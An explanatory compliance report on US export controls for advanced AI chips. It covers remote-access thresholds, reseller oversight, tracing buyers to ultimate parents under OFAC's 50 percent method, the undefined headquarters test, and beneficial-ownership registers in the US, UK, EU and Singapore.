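It is less clear whether to add together the computing power of unrelated customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7 million TPP at one site. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of access by "companies", which suggests a total of 14 million. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean that neither tenant reaches the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both expressions in explaining the rule. Until BIS settles the point, adding all such customers together is safer.

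Related accounts are harder because the provider first has to discover that they are related. In an invented example, a group headquartered in Shanghai wants 1,500 H200s and obtains them in four batches of 375, each totaling about 5.9 million TPP.

| Batch | Total at provider A | What provider A can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account of a Singapore affiliate at provider A | 5.9 million | The account and, if it asks, the parent |
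| Account of a Dubai affiliate at provider A | 11.9 million | The common parent, if it has traced both affiliates |
| Capacity rented through a reseller at provider A | 17.8 million | Only the reseller, unless the reseller names its customers |
| Account at provider B | Unchanged | Nothing, unless the customer mentions it |

The third batch takes provider A over the threshold, but provider A can't see that batch from its own accounts. Shared bank details or log-in addresses may connect the first two even if the corporate charts do not. The fourth batch may not count, because Morrison Foerster describes the rule as adding up computing power by data centre. A group that rents below the threshold from several unconnected providers may therefore be within the law. The group's position is less certain if it then connects the sites itself to train one model, since the providers may not know that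 their data centres have been linked.

A provider can ask its customers what they rent elsewhere, but it can't check their answers against a competitor's accounts. The government is better placed to do that. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms rent chips overseas.

### What to ask at the start

Most later checks compare what the buyer said with what the provider found elsewhere, which is only possible if the buyer answered in writing. The questionnaire should therefore ask for specific facts, with dates and documents, and leave little room for general assurances.

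| Subject | What to ask for | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate chart | Every company between the buyer and its ultimate parent, with country, registration number and percentage held; every owner of 25 percent or more; any smaller shareholder in a D:5 country or Macau; rights to appoint directors | The analyst traces ownership from it and looks for missing layers in the registers |
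| Headquarters | Registered address and the place where senior managers work, for both the buyer and its ultimate parent | The main licence test depends on it, and BIS has not defined the term |
| Directors and senior managers | Full names, including in the original script, dates of birth, nationalities and other posts | Names alone produce many false matches in network screening |
| Funding | Who will pay the invoices; lenders, guarantors and any customer paying in advance | A payer outside the corporate chart may be the real buyer |
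| Site | Installation address, landlord, available power and cooling, links to other data centres | It shows whether the site can run the chips and which sites to add together |
| Intended use | Training, running models or another purpose; number of chips, dates and computing power rented elsewhere | The provider can compare it with purchases and use |
| The buyer's own customers | Names, headquarters, ultimate parents and TPP for each; whether they may sublet | They may be the companies that trigger the licence requirement |

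A buyer's refusal or inability to answer is also informative. The red flags in BIS's 2025 guidance, as quoted by Morgan Lewis, include a customer that won't disclose where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered; a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the chips; and a firm renting out computing power that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. If such a firm says it doesn't track where its users are headquartered, the seller has to inquire further before the order can go ahead.

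A buyer's signed certification gives a provider limited protection. Morgan Lewis advises that self-certifications are still necessary, because no company can investigate everything, but may not outweigh other signs of a violation. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million in a settlement with BIS over violations it had "reason to know" about. A provider would be in a weak position if it held a signed statement that no user is Chinese but its invoices were paid from Shenzhen.

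Morgan Lewis notes that customers in China may be unable to sign the usual clause acknowledging that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests a clause in which each side agrees to share the accurate information that the other needs to comply with its own laws, without endorsing any country's rules. This wording is vaguer, and the firm concedes that it adds uncertainty. But it still commits the buyer to answering questions, which is probably more useful to the provider than the acknowledgement.

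### Resellers and their customers

A cloud provider may know only the reseller that buys from it, and the reseller can answer every question about itself truthfully without revealing who will use the chips. *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes two cases involving Chinese universities. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. Procurement records for a Sichuan University plan to buy access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud named another company as the supplier.

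The data centre still has to account for computing power that reaches companies from D:5 countries and Macau indirectly. Suppose it rents 20 million TPP to a Singapore reseller, and Chinese companies use 9 million of this through the reseller. That is below the 12 million threshold, so the reseller may see no reason to mention it. But the data centre also rents 4 million TPP directly to a company from Shanghai, which brings the total to 13 million. Only the data centre can add the two figures, and only if the reseller reports its own. If the contract requires a report only when the reseller itself exceeds 12 million, the data centre may not learn that its total is over the threshold.

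Contracts with resellers can pass the checks down the chain. At a minimum, they should require the reseller to:

- identify each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent before giving it access;
- supply a list of end users, with the computing power available to each, and update it when customers join, leave or grow;
- put the same terms into its own contracts, and get the provider's consent before a customer sublets;
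- keep its records and let the provider or an independent auditor inspect them;
- suspend a customer at the provider's request while an inquiry is under way.

BIS already requires much of this for chip sales to China. It has also considered data centres' customers when deciding which operators to trust. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators seeking advance approval to receive chips, under a programme begun in October 2024, might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers. The work involved is easy to underestimate. The standing official estimate of the time needed for a BIS licence application is 29.7 minutes, which is unlikely to include finding the parent company of every remote user.

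Resellers have a commercial reason to resist naming their customers. The customer list is often their most valuable asset, and a cloud firm that receives it could approach those customers directly. If a reseller reported only countries and quantities, the provider could calculate the TPP total but couldn't screen the customers or notice that one belonged to the same group as one of its own tenants. A better compromise is to give the names to an independent auditor or a compliance team barred from sharing them with sales staff.

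Audit rights matter because the list may be incomplete. An auditor can start by comparing it with the provider's billing records. If the provider billed a reseller for 1,000 chips throughout March and the customers on the list account for only 700, the reseller has to explain the other 300. They may have been idle, which power readings could help confirm, or someone not on the list may have used them. This comparison won't expose a reseller that puts a false name against the 300 chips. To catch that, the auditor has to pick some customers from the list and check that they exist, pay their own bills and have some use for the computing power.

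An auditor can do this only where the reseller and its government allow it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the success of controls on chip sales to China will depend less on their strictness on paper than on how credibly anyone can audit and enforce them once the chips are there. The same problem arises with a reseller in any country where the provider has no staff and the courts are slow. The provider's only practical remedy may then be to cut off the service, which a hardware seller cannot do.

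Each further firm between the provider and the customer makes the customer's information less reliable. If three firms each record and pass on a customer's details correctly nine times out of ten, the provider will have the right details about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This assumes honest mistakes, but a single dishonest firm can hide all the customers behind it, and the provider has no contract with anyone beyond the first reseller. Many providers would do better to forbid a second layer of subletting than to supervise it. Resellers also have their own reason to cooperate, because BIS says it may put foreign parties involved in evading the November rule on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

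### The case for lower and higher thresholds

The argument for a lower threshold rests partly on how quickly chips improve. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, the number of chips needed to reach it falls automatically, from about 760 H100s to about 200 B300s. But a company that splits its demand also needs fewer chips in total. Small amounts of computing power are still useful for adapting or running an existing model, and BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase would have been far below any threshold under discussion, since at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour it would pay for one eight-chip server for about seven weeks.

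Supporters of a higher threshold can point out that 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is modest for frontier training. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers commonly estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, set the threshold for reporting certain large orders at 253 million TPP, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is about 16,000 H100s. Officials also have limited capacity to read what companies send them. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described the rule's designers as short of money and keen to concentrate on big shipments and big data centres.

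The November rule also appears to be costing companies business. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. A news summary of their work, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. These losses are weak evidence about the right threshold, because some of them probably come from the new licence requirement for the five countries, which applies to orders of any size.

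The two sides are partly arguing about different checks. A low threshold makes sense for asking every tenant of advanced chips for its headquarters and ultimate parent, because asking takes little effort and a provider can't tell which accounts belong together without the answers. Obtaining documents for each layer of ownership, screening every director and auditing a reseller's customers can take days. A provider that tried to do this for every tenant with a few servers would soon do it badly.

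## Tracing a buyer to its ultimate parent

Tracing ownership starts with the corporate chart that a buyer supplies with its questionnaire. An analyst extends the chart upwards until every branch ends, then applies each legal test separately, because ownership, control and headquarters can be in three different countries. For example, a buyer can be half owned by a Chinese company, controlled by a Japanese shareholder and managed from Singapore.

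### The procedure

1. Put the buyer at the bottom of a page and draw an arrow to it from each of its shareholders.
2. Check that the shareholdings add up to 100 percent. If they reach only 82, add a box marked "unknown, 18 percent".
3. Beside each arrow, write the percentage of shares, the percentage of votes, any right to appoint directors or veto decisions, and the date of the information.
4. Do the same for every shareholder that is itself a company, fund or trust, one layer at a time.
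5. End a branch only at a natural person, a state or a widely held company, meaning one with so many shareholders that none of them can direct it. A nominee is not an end, because somebody else stands behind the nominee.
6. Apply each legal test to the finished graph and record each result separately, with the date.

Following only the largest shareholder at each layer quickly finds the ultimate parent in an ordinary corporate group, but it misses small stakes that add up, as well as the minority owners in D:5 countries whom BIS expects data centres to know about.

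The "unknown" box helps an analyst decide how much further to dig. If a firm on the Entity List holds 35 percent of the buyer and the unknown part is 18 percent, listed firms could hold as much as 53 percent, so the analyst cannot rule out a 50 percent stake. If the listed firm holds 20 percent, the total cannot exceed 38 percent, so the missing shareholders cannot bring it to 50 percent, though they could still matter for the other tests.

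A provider also has to decide when to treat a company as widely held. One reasonable policy is to stop tracing at a company listed on an exchange that requires large shareholders to identify themselves, if none of them has more than 10 percent of the votes. The analyst still records where that company is headquartered, since it may be the ultimate parent. All of this assumes that the percentages are accurate, which has to be checked separately using registers and documents.

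### Two ways to calculate an indirect stake

In this invented structure, Harbour Ltd wants to buy AI servers for a data centre in Japan:

```
Summit Ltd (on the Entity List,            Mr Tan
headquarters in China)                     (lives in Singapore)
      |                                         |
      |  50%                                    |  50%
      +--------------------+--------------------+
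                           v
              Bridge Ltd (Singapore)       Ms Sato
                           |               (lives in Japan)
                           |  50%               |  50%
                           +---------+----------+
                                     v
                           Harbour Ltd (Japan)
```

The obvious way to calculate Summit's stake in Harbour is to multiply the two ownership shares. Summit owns half of Bridge and Bridge owns half of Harbour, so Summit's stake is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Summit would receive that share of Harbour's profits if Harbour and Bridge paid out everything they earned.

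The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office, keeps a list of "blocked" persons, whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. A company is also blocked if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of it, and it then counts as a blocked owner of the companies below it. OFAC applies this test at each level of ownership and does not multiply percentages down the chain. Akin Gump's *New Sanctions Guidance* (2014) quotes OFAC's explanation that indirect ownership means owning shares through entities at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons.

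If Summit were on OFAC's list, the analyst would mark Bridge as blocked because Summit owns half of it. Harbour would also be blocked because Bridge owns half of it, even though Summit's multiplied share of Harbour is only 25 percent. Blocking passes only from an owner to the companies it owns, so Summit's own parent and sister companies would stay unblocked unless OFAC had listed them or other blocked persons owned enough of them.

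According to Kharon, which sells sanctions-screening data, the Affiliates Rule follows OFAC's method. The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, but if it returns in the same form, Harbour will come under Summit's Entity List restrictions. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* notes that even during the suspension, BIS cautions exporters to look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

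The two calculations can differ in either direction:

| Summit's holding | Multiplied share of Harbour | Result under the 50 percent method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of Bridge, which owns 50% of Harbour | 25% | Covered |
| A chain of four 50% links | 6.25% | Covered |
| 49% of Bridge, which owns all of Harbour | 49% | Not covered |
| 25% of Harbour directly, and 50% of Bridge, which owns another 25% | 37.5% | Covered, because 25 + 25 = 50 |
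| 25% of Harbour directly, and 49% of Bridge, which owns another 25% | 37.25% | Not covered, because only the direct 25% counts |

The results make more sense as a rough measure of influence than as a measure of money. A shareholder with half of a company can usually block its decisions, and adding another layer of ownership does not dilute that power the way it dilutes the shareholder's share of the profits. The legal test is still based on ownership, however, and Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* points out that OFAC's guidance does not cover control. If Summit owned 40 percent of Bridge and had the right to appoint its whole board, the 50 percent method alone would not cover Bridge or Harbour.

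### Two listed owners with 25 percent each

Suppose Bridge is no longer part of the structure. Summit now owns 25 percent of Harbour directly, another listed firm called Ridge Ltd owns 25 percent, and Ms Sato keeps her half. Neither listed firm owns 50 percent alone, but together they do, so the method covers Harbour. The two firms do not need to be related or to act together.

OFAC began to add stakes in this way on 13 August 2014, reversing its earlier advice. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* quotes OFAC's own example, which also has two blocked persons with 25 percent each. (SDN stands for Specially Designated Nationals, the name of OFAC's main sanctions list.)

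For example, the United States put the brothers Boris and Arkady Rotenberg on the list in March 2014. Each had a minority stake in Russia's SMP Bank, and together they had more than half. According to JD Supra's *New OFAC Guidance on 50% Rule*, the bank was not blocked under the guidance of the time, so OFAC had to list it by name. Under the revised guidance, the brothers' combined stake would have been enough to block it.

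An analyst therefore has to check every shareholder, including small ones, against the lists. A search for a single majority owner would find nothing wrong with Harbour in this version.

### Beneficial owners of the same buyer

Beneficial-ownership law is meant to identify people, and under FinCEN's definition a person qualifies by holding a 25 percent stake in a company or having substantial control over it. Under FinCEN's reporting rule, people with substantial control include senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove those officers or a majority of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions.

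In the original structure, Ms Sato qualifies with her 50 percent. Mr Tan owns half of Bridge, so multiplying the stakes gives him 25 percent of Harbour, which is just enough. Harbour's chief executive qualifies as a senior officer. If Summit's largest individual shareholder owns 30 percent of Summit, that person has only 7.5 percent of Harbour (0.3 × 0.25) and does not qualify through ownership.

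The answer could then be three people who live in Singapore and Japan. Summit's 25 percent does not appear because Summit is a company. A provider that copied a bank's form and asked only for beneficial owners could miss the listed Chinese shareholder unless it also asked who can appoint Harbour's directors. If Summit's chairman can choose Harbour's chief executive, he exercises substantial control and belongs on the list of beneficial owners.

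### The headquarters test on the same buyer

The result of the headquarters test depends on whether Harbour's ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Summit's presence on the Entity List doesn't affect it. The difficulty is deciding whether Summit is a parent at all.

If a parent must hold more than half of the shares, Harbour has no parent. The test then uses the location of Harbour's own headquarters, which is in Japan, and does not require a licence. If exactly half is enough, Bridge is Harbour's parent and Summit is its ultimate parent, so the sale needs a licence. If the test depends on control, the analyst has to read the shareholders' agreements. These might let Summit appoint the chair of Bridge, who has a casting vote when the board is tied, and let Bridge appoint most of Harbour's directors. Summit would then control Harbour even though its multiplied share is only 25 percent.

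A buyer's address can be misleading too. CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese ownership. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the headquarters test applies to destinations outside the United States. A delivery to such a company within California would therefore not trigger the test, although a shipment to its data centre in Malaysia could.

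Such a company still needs a licence under the headquarters test if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. A seller that checked only the exclusion for American groups in the five added countries might wrongly treat the company as exempt, because its own headquarters is in the United States, and ship without a licence.

### What BIS has said about the two terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" in its May 2026 guidance without defining either. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, addresses only which products the guidance covers, namely the chips themselves and servers and other products containing them. The summary of the November rule repeats both terms without explaining them. A seller's lawyers should check the general definitions in part 772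 of the regulations and the text of section 744.24 before relying on a definition of their own.

The wording of the guidance is only weak evidence on whether a company can have two ultimate parents, which matters for a joint venture with equal partners. In one place it refers to companies with "an ultimate parent company" in a D:5 country, which could mean that two are possible. But elsewhere it uses "whose ultimate parent company", and BIS probably did not choose "an" with joint ventures in mind.

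Other areas of law suggest possible definitions. Under international accounting standards, a parent is a company that controls another, and it normally has to include that company in its consolidated accounts. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 case about which courts could hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as the place where its senior officers direct and coordinate its work. The court said this would normally be the headquarters, if the company is actually run from there and does not just hold board meetings there. BIS does not have to follow either definition, but a seller could defend both as reasonable.

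A reasonable definition of "parent" may not be enough to protect hardware sellers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* warns that BIS could enforce the headquarters test on a strict liability basis, without having to prove that the exporter knew about the Chinese parent. A seller that decided in good faith that a half-owner was not a parent could still have broken the law if BIS disagreed. The remote access rule requires "knowledge", so a provider is in a better position under that rule if it has a sensible definition and a record of how it applied the definition.

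The safest policy is to treat a company as a parent if it meets any plausible definition: it owns at least half of the buyer's shares or votes, can appoint most of the buyer's board, or includes the buyer in its consolidated accounts. To decide where a company is headquartered, the seller can record both its registered office and the place where its senior managers work, and treat it as Chinese if either is in China. This will catch some companies that BIS would not regard as Chinese. For an important customer, the seller can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

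When a buyer wants to use the exclusion for American groups, by contrast, the seller should accept an American headquarters only if the buyer or its parent meets every plausible definition. A half-American joint venture in Thailand might have an American parent under a loose definition but not under a strict one, and the seller should not rely on the loose definition to ship without a licence.

### Structures that complicate the graph

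Circular holdings occur when a company owns part of its own owner. Suppose Summit owns 60 percent of Bridge, Harbour owns the other 40 percent, and Bridge owns half of Harbour. An analyst walking upwards from Harbour would reach Bridge and then arrive back at Harbour. Simple multiplication gives Summit 30 percent of Harbour (0.6 × 0.5), but this leaves out what Summit owns through the loop. If *b* is Summit's full share of Bridge and *h* is its full share of Harbour, then:

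```
b = 0.6 + 0.4h
h = 0.5b

so b = 0.6 + 0.2b = 0.75, and h = 0.375
```

Summit's full share is 37.5 percent. The 50 percent method is easier here. The analyst marks Bridge as covered because Summit owns 60 percent of it, then marks Harbour because Bridge owns 50 percent of it, and stops when another pass around the graph adds no new company.

An owner's percentage of the votes can also differ from their percentage of the shares. A founder may own 20 percent of a company's shares, each with ten votes, while everyone else's shares have one vote each. For every 100 shares, the founder has 200 votes out of 280, or 71 percent. An analyst who recorded only the shares would mark the company as widely held and stop tracing its ownership, although one person controls it. If the founder holds those shares through a company in Beijing, that company may well be the ultimate parent.

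A company can control another without owning any of its shares. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so many of them use a variable interest entity. Foreign investors buy shares in a company registered in a place such as the Cayman Islands, and that company controls the Chinese business through contracts. A Chinese firm could use similar contracts to control a data centre company abroad. It might lend the company all its money, take an exclusive right to manage it, and hold an option to buy its shares for a token price. The share register would show only local owners, and the 50 percent method would give the Chinese firm a stake of zero. To find this control, the analyst needs the loan, management and option agreements.

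In a typical investment fund, limited partners provide most of the capital and a general partner decides how to invest it. A fund could therefore get 60 percent of its capital from an investor in Shenzhen, China, but be controlled by a manager in Singapore. The analyst should draw an arrow for each, labelling the investor's with its share of the capital and the manager's with its powers. The investor matters to the due diligence that BIS requires, even if the licence test depends on where the manager is headquartered.

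When a trust holds shares in a buyer, the ownership chart has to show several parties. The trustee is the legal owner of the shares, and the beneficiaries receive the income. The settlor, who put the shares into the trust, may have kept the right to take them back or replace the trustee. A certificate that names only the trustee, like one that names only a nominee, reveals little about who benefits from the shares or can take them back.

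If two partners each own 50 percent of a joint venture and one is a listed firm, the 50 percent method covers the venture regardless of who runs it. For the headquarters test, the analyst works out whose decision prevails when the partners disagree by checking who appoints the chief executive, who has the casting vote, and which partner can buy out the other. If the agreement leaves the partners equal on all these points, the seller can treat both as parents, and the venture then requires a licence application if either partner is Chinese.

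When a branch of ownership ends at a state, the analyst takes the highest company below the state, often a state holding company, as the candidate for ultimate parent, because a state is not a company and has no headquarters in the ordinary sense. This is easy when a Beijing holding company owns the whole buyer, and much harder when it owns only part. In *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), CBS News reported on 4 December that the Chinese government partly owns a company in Southeast Asia that Nvidia has called a core strategic partner. CBS also alleged that the company has links to the Chinese military and work with four blacklisted Chinese entities. Partial state ownership alone would not make the parent Chinese. An analyst would also need to know the size of the stake, the votes and board seats that come with it, and who owns the rest.

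When a company has moved its headquarters, the analyst should check dates as well as addresses. Suppose a Shanghai start-up sets up a company in Singapore and announces that this is now its headquarters. If the Shanghai company still owns the Singapore one, the ultimate parent has not moved. If the Singapore company has become the owner, the analyst should find out whether the senior managers and their staff moved too, and when. If the founder personally owns both companies, neither is the other's parent, so the headquarters test as worded would not cover a sale to the Singapore company if its managers really work there. The same person would still control both firms, which is a good reason to ask who will use the chips.

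### The case for and against a fixed percentage

An owner who knows the threshold can sell just enough shares to fall below it. If Summit sold 1 percent of Bridge to a business partner, its multiplied share of Harbour would fall only from 25 to 24.5 percent, but the 50 percent method would no longer cover Bridge, Harbour or anything below them. Summit might lose very little power, because in a company with many small shareholders, 49 percent of the votes is a majority of those cast whenever turnout is below 98 percent.

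In one large, public case, OFAC lifted sanctions on the Russian metals and energy group En+ in January 2019 after Oleg Deripaska, who remained under sanctions, cut his stake from about 70 percent to about 45 percent. OFAC had negotiated terms that also limited his voting rights and changed the board, so it evidently did not think a smaller shareholding would be enough to end his control. It is much harder to know how often owners reduce their stakes quietly, because ordinary business deals also commonly produce 49 percent stakes.

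Defenders of a fixed percentage, or "bright line", reply that thousands of sellers have to apply the rule, and most of them cannot judge who really controls a foreign company. With a percentage, two sellers looking at the same shareholdings should reach the same answer. That predictability matters more if a seller can be liable without knowing the facts. In the notice introducing the Affiliates Rule, BIS (2025) said it chose 50 percent to match Treasury practice and so limit the extra burden on business.

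They can also argue that evasion is harder than it looks. If Summit really sells its 1 percent, the buyer could one day vote against it. If the buyer secretly holds the shares for Summit, Summit still owns 50 percent, and claiming to have sold them is a false statement about ownership rather than a way around the threshold.

A listed party's stake in a buyer can matter even when it is below 50 percent. BIS warned in the Affiliates Rule that companies with significant minority ownership by listed parties, or other ties to them, pose a risk of diversion. Dorsey & Whitney's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) interprets this as calling for heightened due diligence. The warning makes it riskier for a seller to ignore a 49 percent stake, but because "significant" has no set percentage, it also brings back some of the uncertainty that the 50 percent threshold was meant to remove.

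Lowering the threshold to 25 percent would not solve the problem, since owners could hold 24 percent. A test based on control is harder to avoid by selling a few shares, but it can leave sellers guessing, as the undefined terms in the headquarters test do. Combining a fixed threshold with a duty to inquire below it is probably better than using either alone, provided that analysts record how stakes change over time. A listed firm that has owned 49 percent of a buyer for ten years may not have had export controls in mind. If its stake fell from 55 to 49 percent in the month after its listing, the seller should ask who bought the shares, how they paid and what rights the listed firm kept.

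## Verifying ownership with registers and documents

Most of the percentages on an ownership chart come from the buyer. To check them, an analyst needs evidence for each company and each shareholding, preferably from a source the buyer does not control. Open Ownership, a non-profit, publishes a data standard for ownership registers. The standard treats people, companies and the relationships between them as separate statements. This separation also helps with checking, because a register can name a real person and still be wrong about what that person owns.

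### Who files, who may look and who checks

A company register shows that a company exists and, in many countries, who its directors and legal shareholders are. A beneficial-ownership register lists the people who ultimately own or control it. The company register is often more useful for the headquarters test because it can show a parent company in Shanghai, while a beneficial-ownership register might list only the people behind that parent.

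The table covers beneficial-ownership information in the places that matter most for AI chips.

| Place | Who must file | Who may look | Checks on the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since March 2025, only certain foreign companies registered to do business there, and only about foreign owners | Authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks | Little routine checking |
| United Kingdom | Nearly all companies | Anyone, free of charge | Identity checks on directors and controllers since November 2025 |
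| European Union | Companies in every member state | Authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a "legitimate interest" | Varies by country |
| Singapore | Most companies, since July 2020 | Authorities | Audits of under 1 percent of entities |
| Malaysia | Most companies, since April 2024; the threshold is 20 percent | Mainly authorities | Mostly left to the company and its secretary |
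| Hong Kong | Nobody; since March 2018 each company has kept its own register of controllers | Law enforcement | Mostly left to the company |
| Mainland China | Most companies, since November 2024 | Authorities and institutions with anti-money-laundering duties | Banks report discrepancies they find |
| British Virgin Islands | Most companies, since January 2025; the threshold is 10 percent | Authorities; the government planned a legitimate-interest route for 2026 | The company's registered agent checks its client |
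| Cayman Islands | Most companies, through a licensed service provider, since July 2024 | Authorities and, since 2025, people with a legitimate interest | The service provider checks its client |

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Under the Corporate Transparency Act, US companies began reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury in January 2024. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, and its bureau FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. It will also delete the information US persons had already reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the final rule took effect on 14 August and requires reports only from certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction.

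A company formed in California now reports nothing to FinCEN, even if all its owners live in China, so FinCEN's database would not help investigators trace Chinese-owned Californian chip buyers of the kind CBS News described. Chip sellers lost little directly, since the law never let them search the database. State company registers generally do not list shareholders. When a buyer claims an American parent, the best public evidence is often the parent's annual report to the securities regulator, which must list significant subsidiaries. A private American group files no such report, so the seller has to rely on documents.

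The UK register is the most open of the nine. Anyone can look up a company's directors, shareholders and "people with significant control". People with significant control hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or control the company in another way (Companies House, *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)*, 2026).

For most of its history, Companies House, the UK registry, accepted names without checking them. Since 18 November 2025, directors and controllers have had to prove who they are. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) explains that a person passes an identity check, receives a personal code, and uses the code to link that identity to each of their companies. A year after the start, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that about 90 percent of live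 companies had complied. Verification had led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers.

Those are real improvements, but they confirm who a person is, not who owns the company. In the earlier example of Buyer Ltd, Mr Hale holds 80 percent of Group Ltd as a nominee for Ms Ortiz. He could pass the check with his own passport, and the register would still not show her. The people doing the checks can also be a weak point. By 31 March 2026, authorised service providers, such as accountants and formation agents, had verified 783,000 people, and Companies House had struck off 56 providers and suspended 74. Companies House lists complicit providers, front directors, false filings and circular ownership among the common forms of register abuse.

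Foreign companies that own land in the UK must register their beneficial owners, and 33,100 had done so by March 2026. If a British Virgin Islands company in a buyer's ownership chain owns a London office, an analyst may find its declared owners in the UK register without access to the islands' own register. For a trust, the public part of the UK register gives only the trustee's name, but people have been able to apply for the rest since August 2025.

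### The European Union after the 2022 ruling

From 2018, EU law required every member state to let the public search its beneficial-ownership register. The Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg. It held that open access infringed the rights to privacy and data protection because an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) counts at least eight countries that suspended public access immediately afterwards. The group disputes the court's reasoning because the registers do not disclose anyone's net worth and owners can usually give a work address.

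The court has since applied similar reasoning to shareholders. Latvia published the names, identity numbers and contact addresses of everyone who held shares in its public limited companies, and anyone could download them anonymously. In a case brought by 17 minority shareholders, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced on 3 September that EU law rules out putting such personal data online without conditions (*EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all shareholders*, 2026). The objection is to publishing personal data, so countries should still be able to publish the names of corporate shareholders, which the headquarters test mostly needs.

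Under a 2024 directive, access to ownership registers depends on having a legitimate interest. The text, which LawPlayer reproduces, presumes such an interest for journalists and civil society groups working on money laundering. It also covers anyone "likely to enter into a transaction" with a company who wants to keep the transaction free of links to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A chip seller is clearly likely to enter into a transaction, but it would find the required purpose harder to show, because a breach of US export rules is not automatically one of the crimes that European money-laundering law covers. A seller with real doubts about where the buyer's money came from has a stronger application than one that only wants to identify the buyer's ultimate parent.

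Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. Because a rush of applications was expected, the Council of the European Union (2024) text suspended the deadlines for answering them during the first four months. Many governments missed the July deadline. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) followed the 18 states to which the European Commission sent formal notices on 25 September, and found that by 25 November only Austria had both passed a new law and put working access in place. Austria now decides within 12 working days, and its approvals are valid across the EU. France received a notice even though it already had a working system. It has limited its register to people with a legitimate interest since July 2024, and a decree of April 2026 lists who qualifies, according to Service Public's *New conditions for access to the Beneficial Owners Register*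 (2025).

For *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, Transparency International tested access by requesting data in 14 EU countries before the new rules applied. Sweden granted access at once, France and Austria took about 20 days, and Hungary refused after four months. Ireland refused because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Nearly all the online portals required a national or EU electronic identity, which shuts out a server maker in Taiwan or California. None of the registers supplied historical data, so an analyst could not have seen an owner's stake in a listed firm fall below 25 percent the month after the listing. The directive now requires member states to provide that history. A commercial seller might have done worse than Transparency International, a well-known anti-corruption group with a more obvious claim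 to access.

### Singapore

Singapore matters because many regional data-centre companies and resellers incorporate there. The public can buy basic information on directors and shareholders from the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA). Beneficial owners are listed in a separate central register. According to ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*, this register is closed to the public, and late filing carries fines of up to S$25,000.

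The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, inspected Singapore's system in July 2025. Its *Mutual Evaluation Report of Singapore* (2026) found that ACRA, the company registrar, does not verify ownership information before entering it. ACRA relies on the corporate service providers that set up most companies, but 45 percent of these providers, all in the lower risk categories, were not inspected in the period under review. ACRA has audited the ownership filings of less than 1 percent of the entities on its register, and did not target riskier types of business.

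One gap in Singapore's central register bears directly on chip sales. At the end of 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1 percent of the register, had listed only foreign corporations as their controllers, and companies do not have to find out who controls such a corporation. Variable capital companies, a type of investment company, don't file with the central register, and neither do foreign companies that operate without registering in Singapore. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) rates the country's ownership transparency as moderately effective, the second-lowest of four grades.

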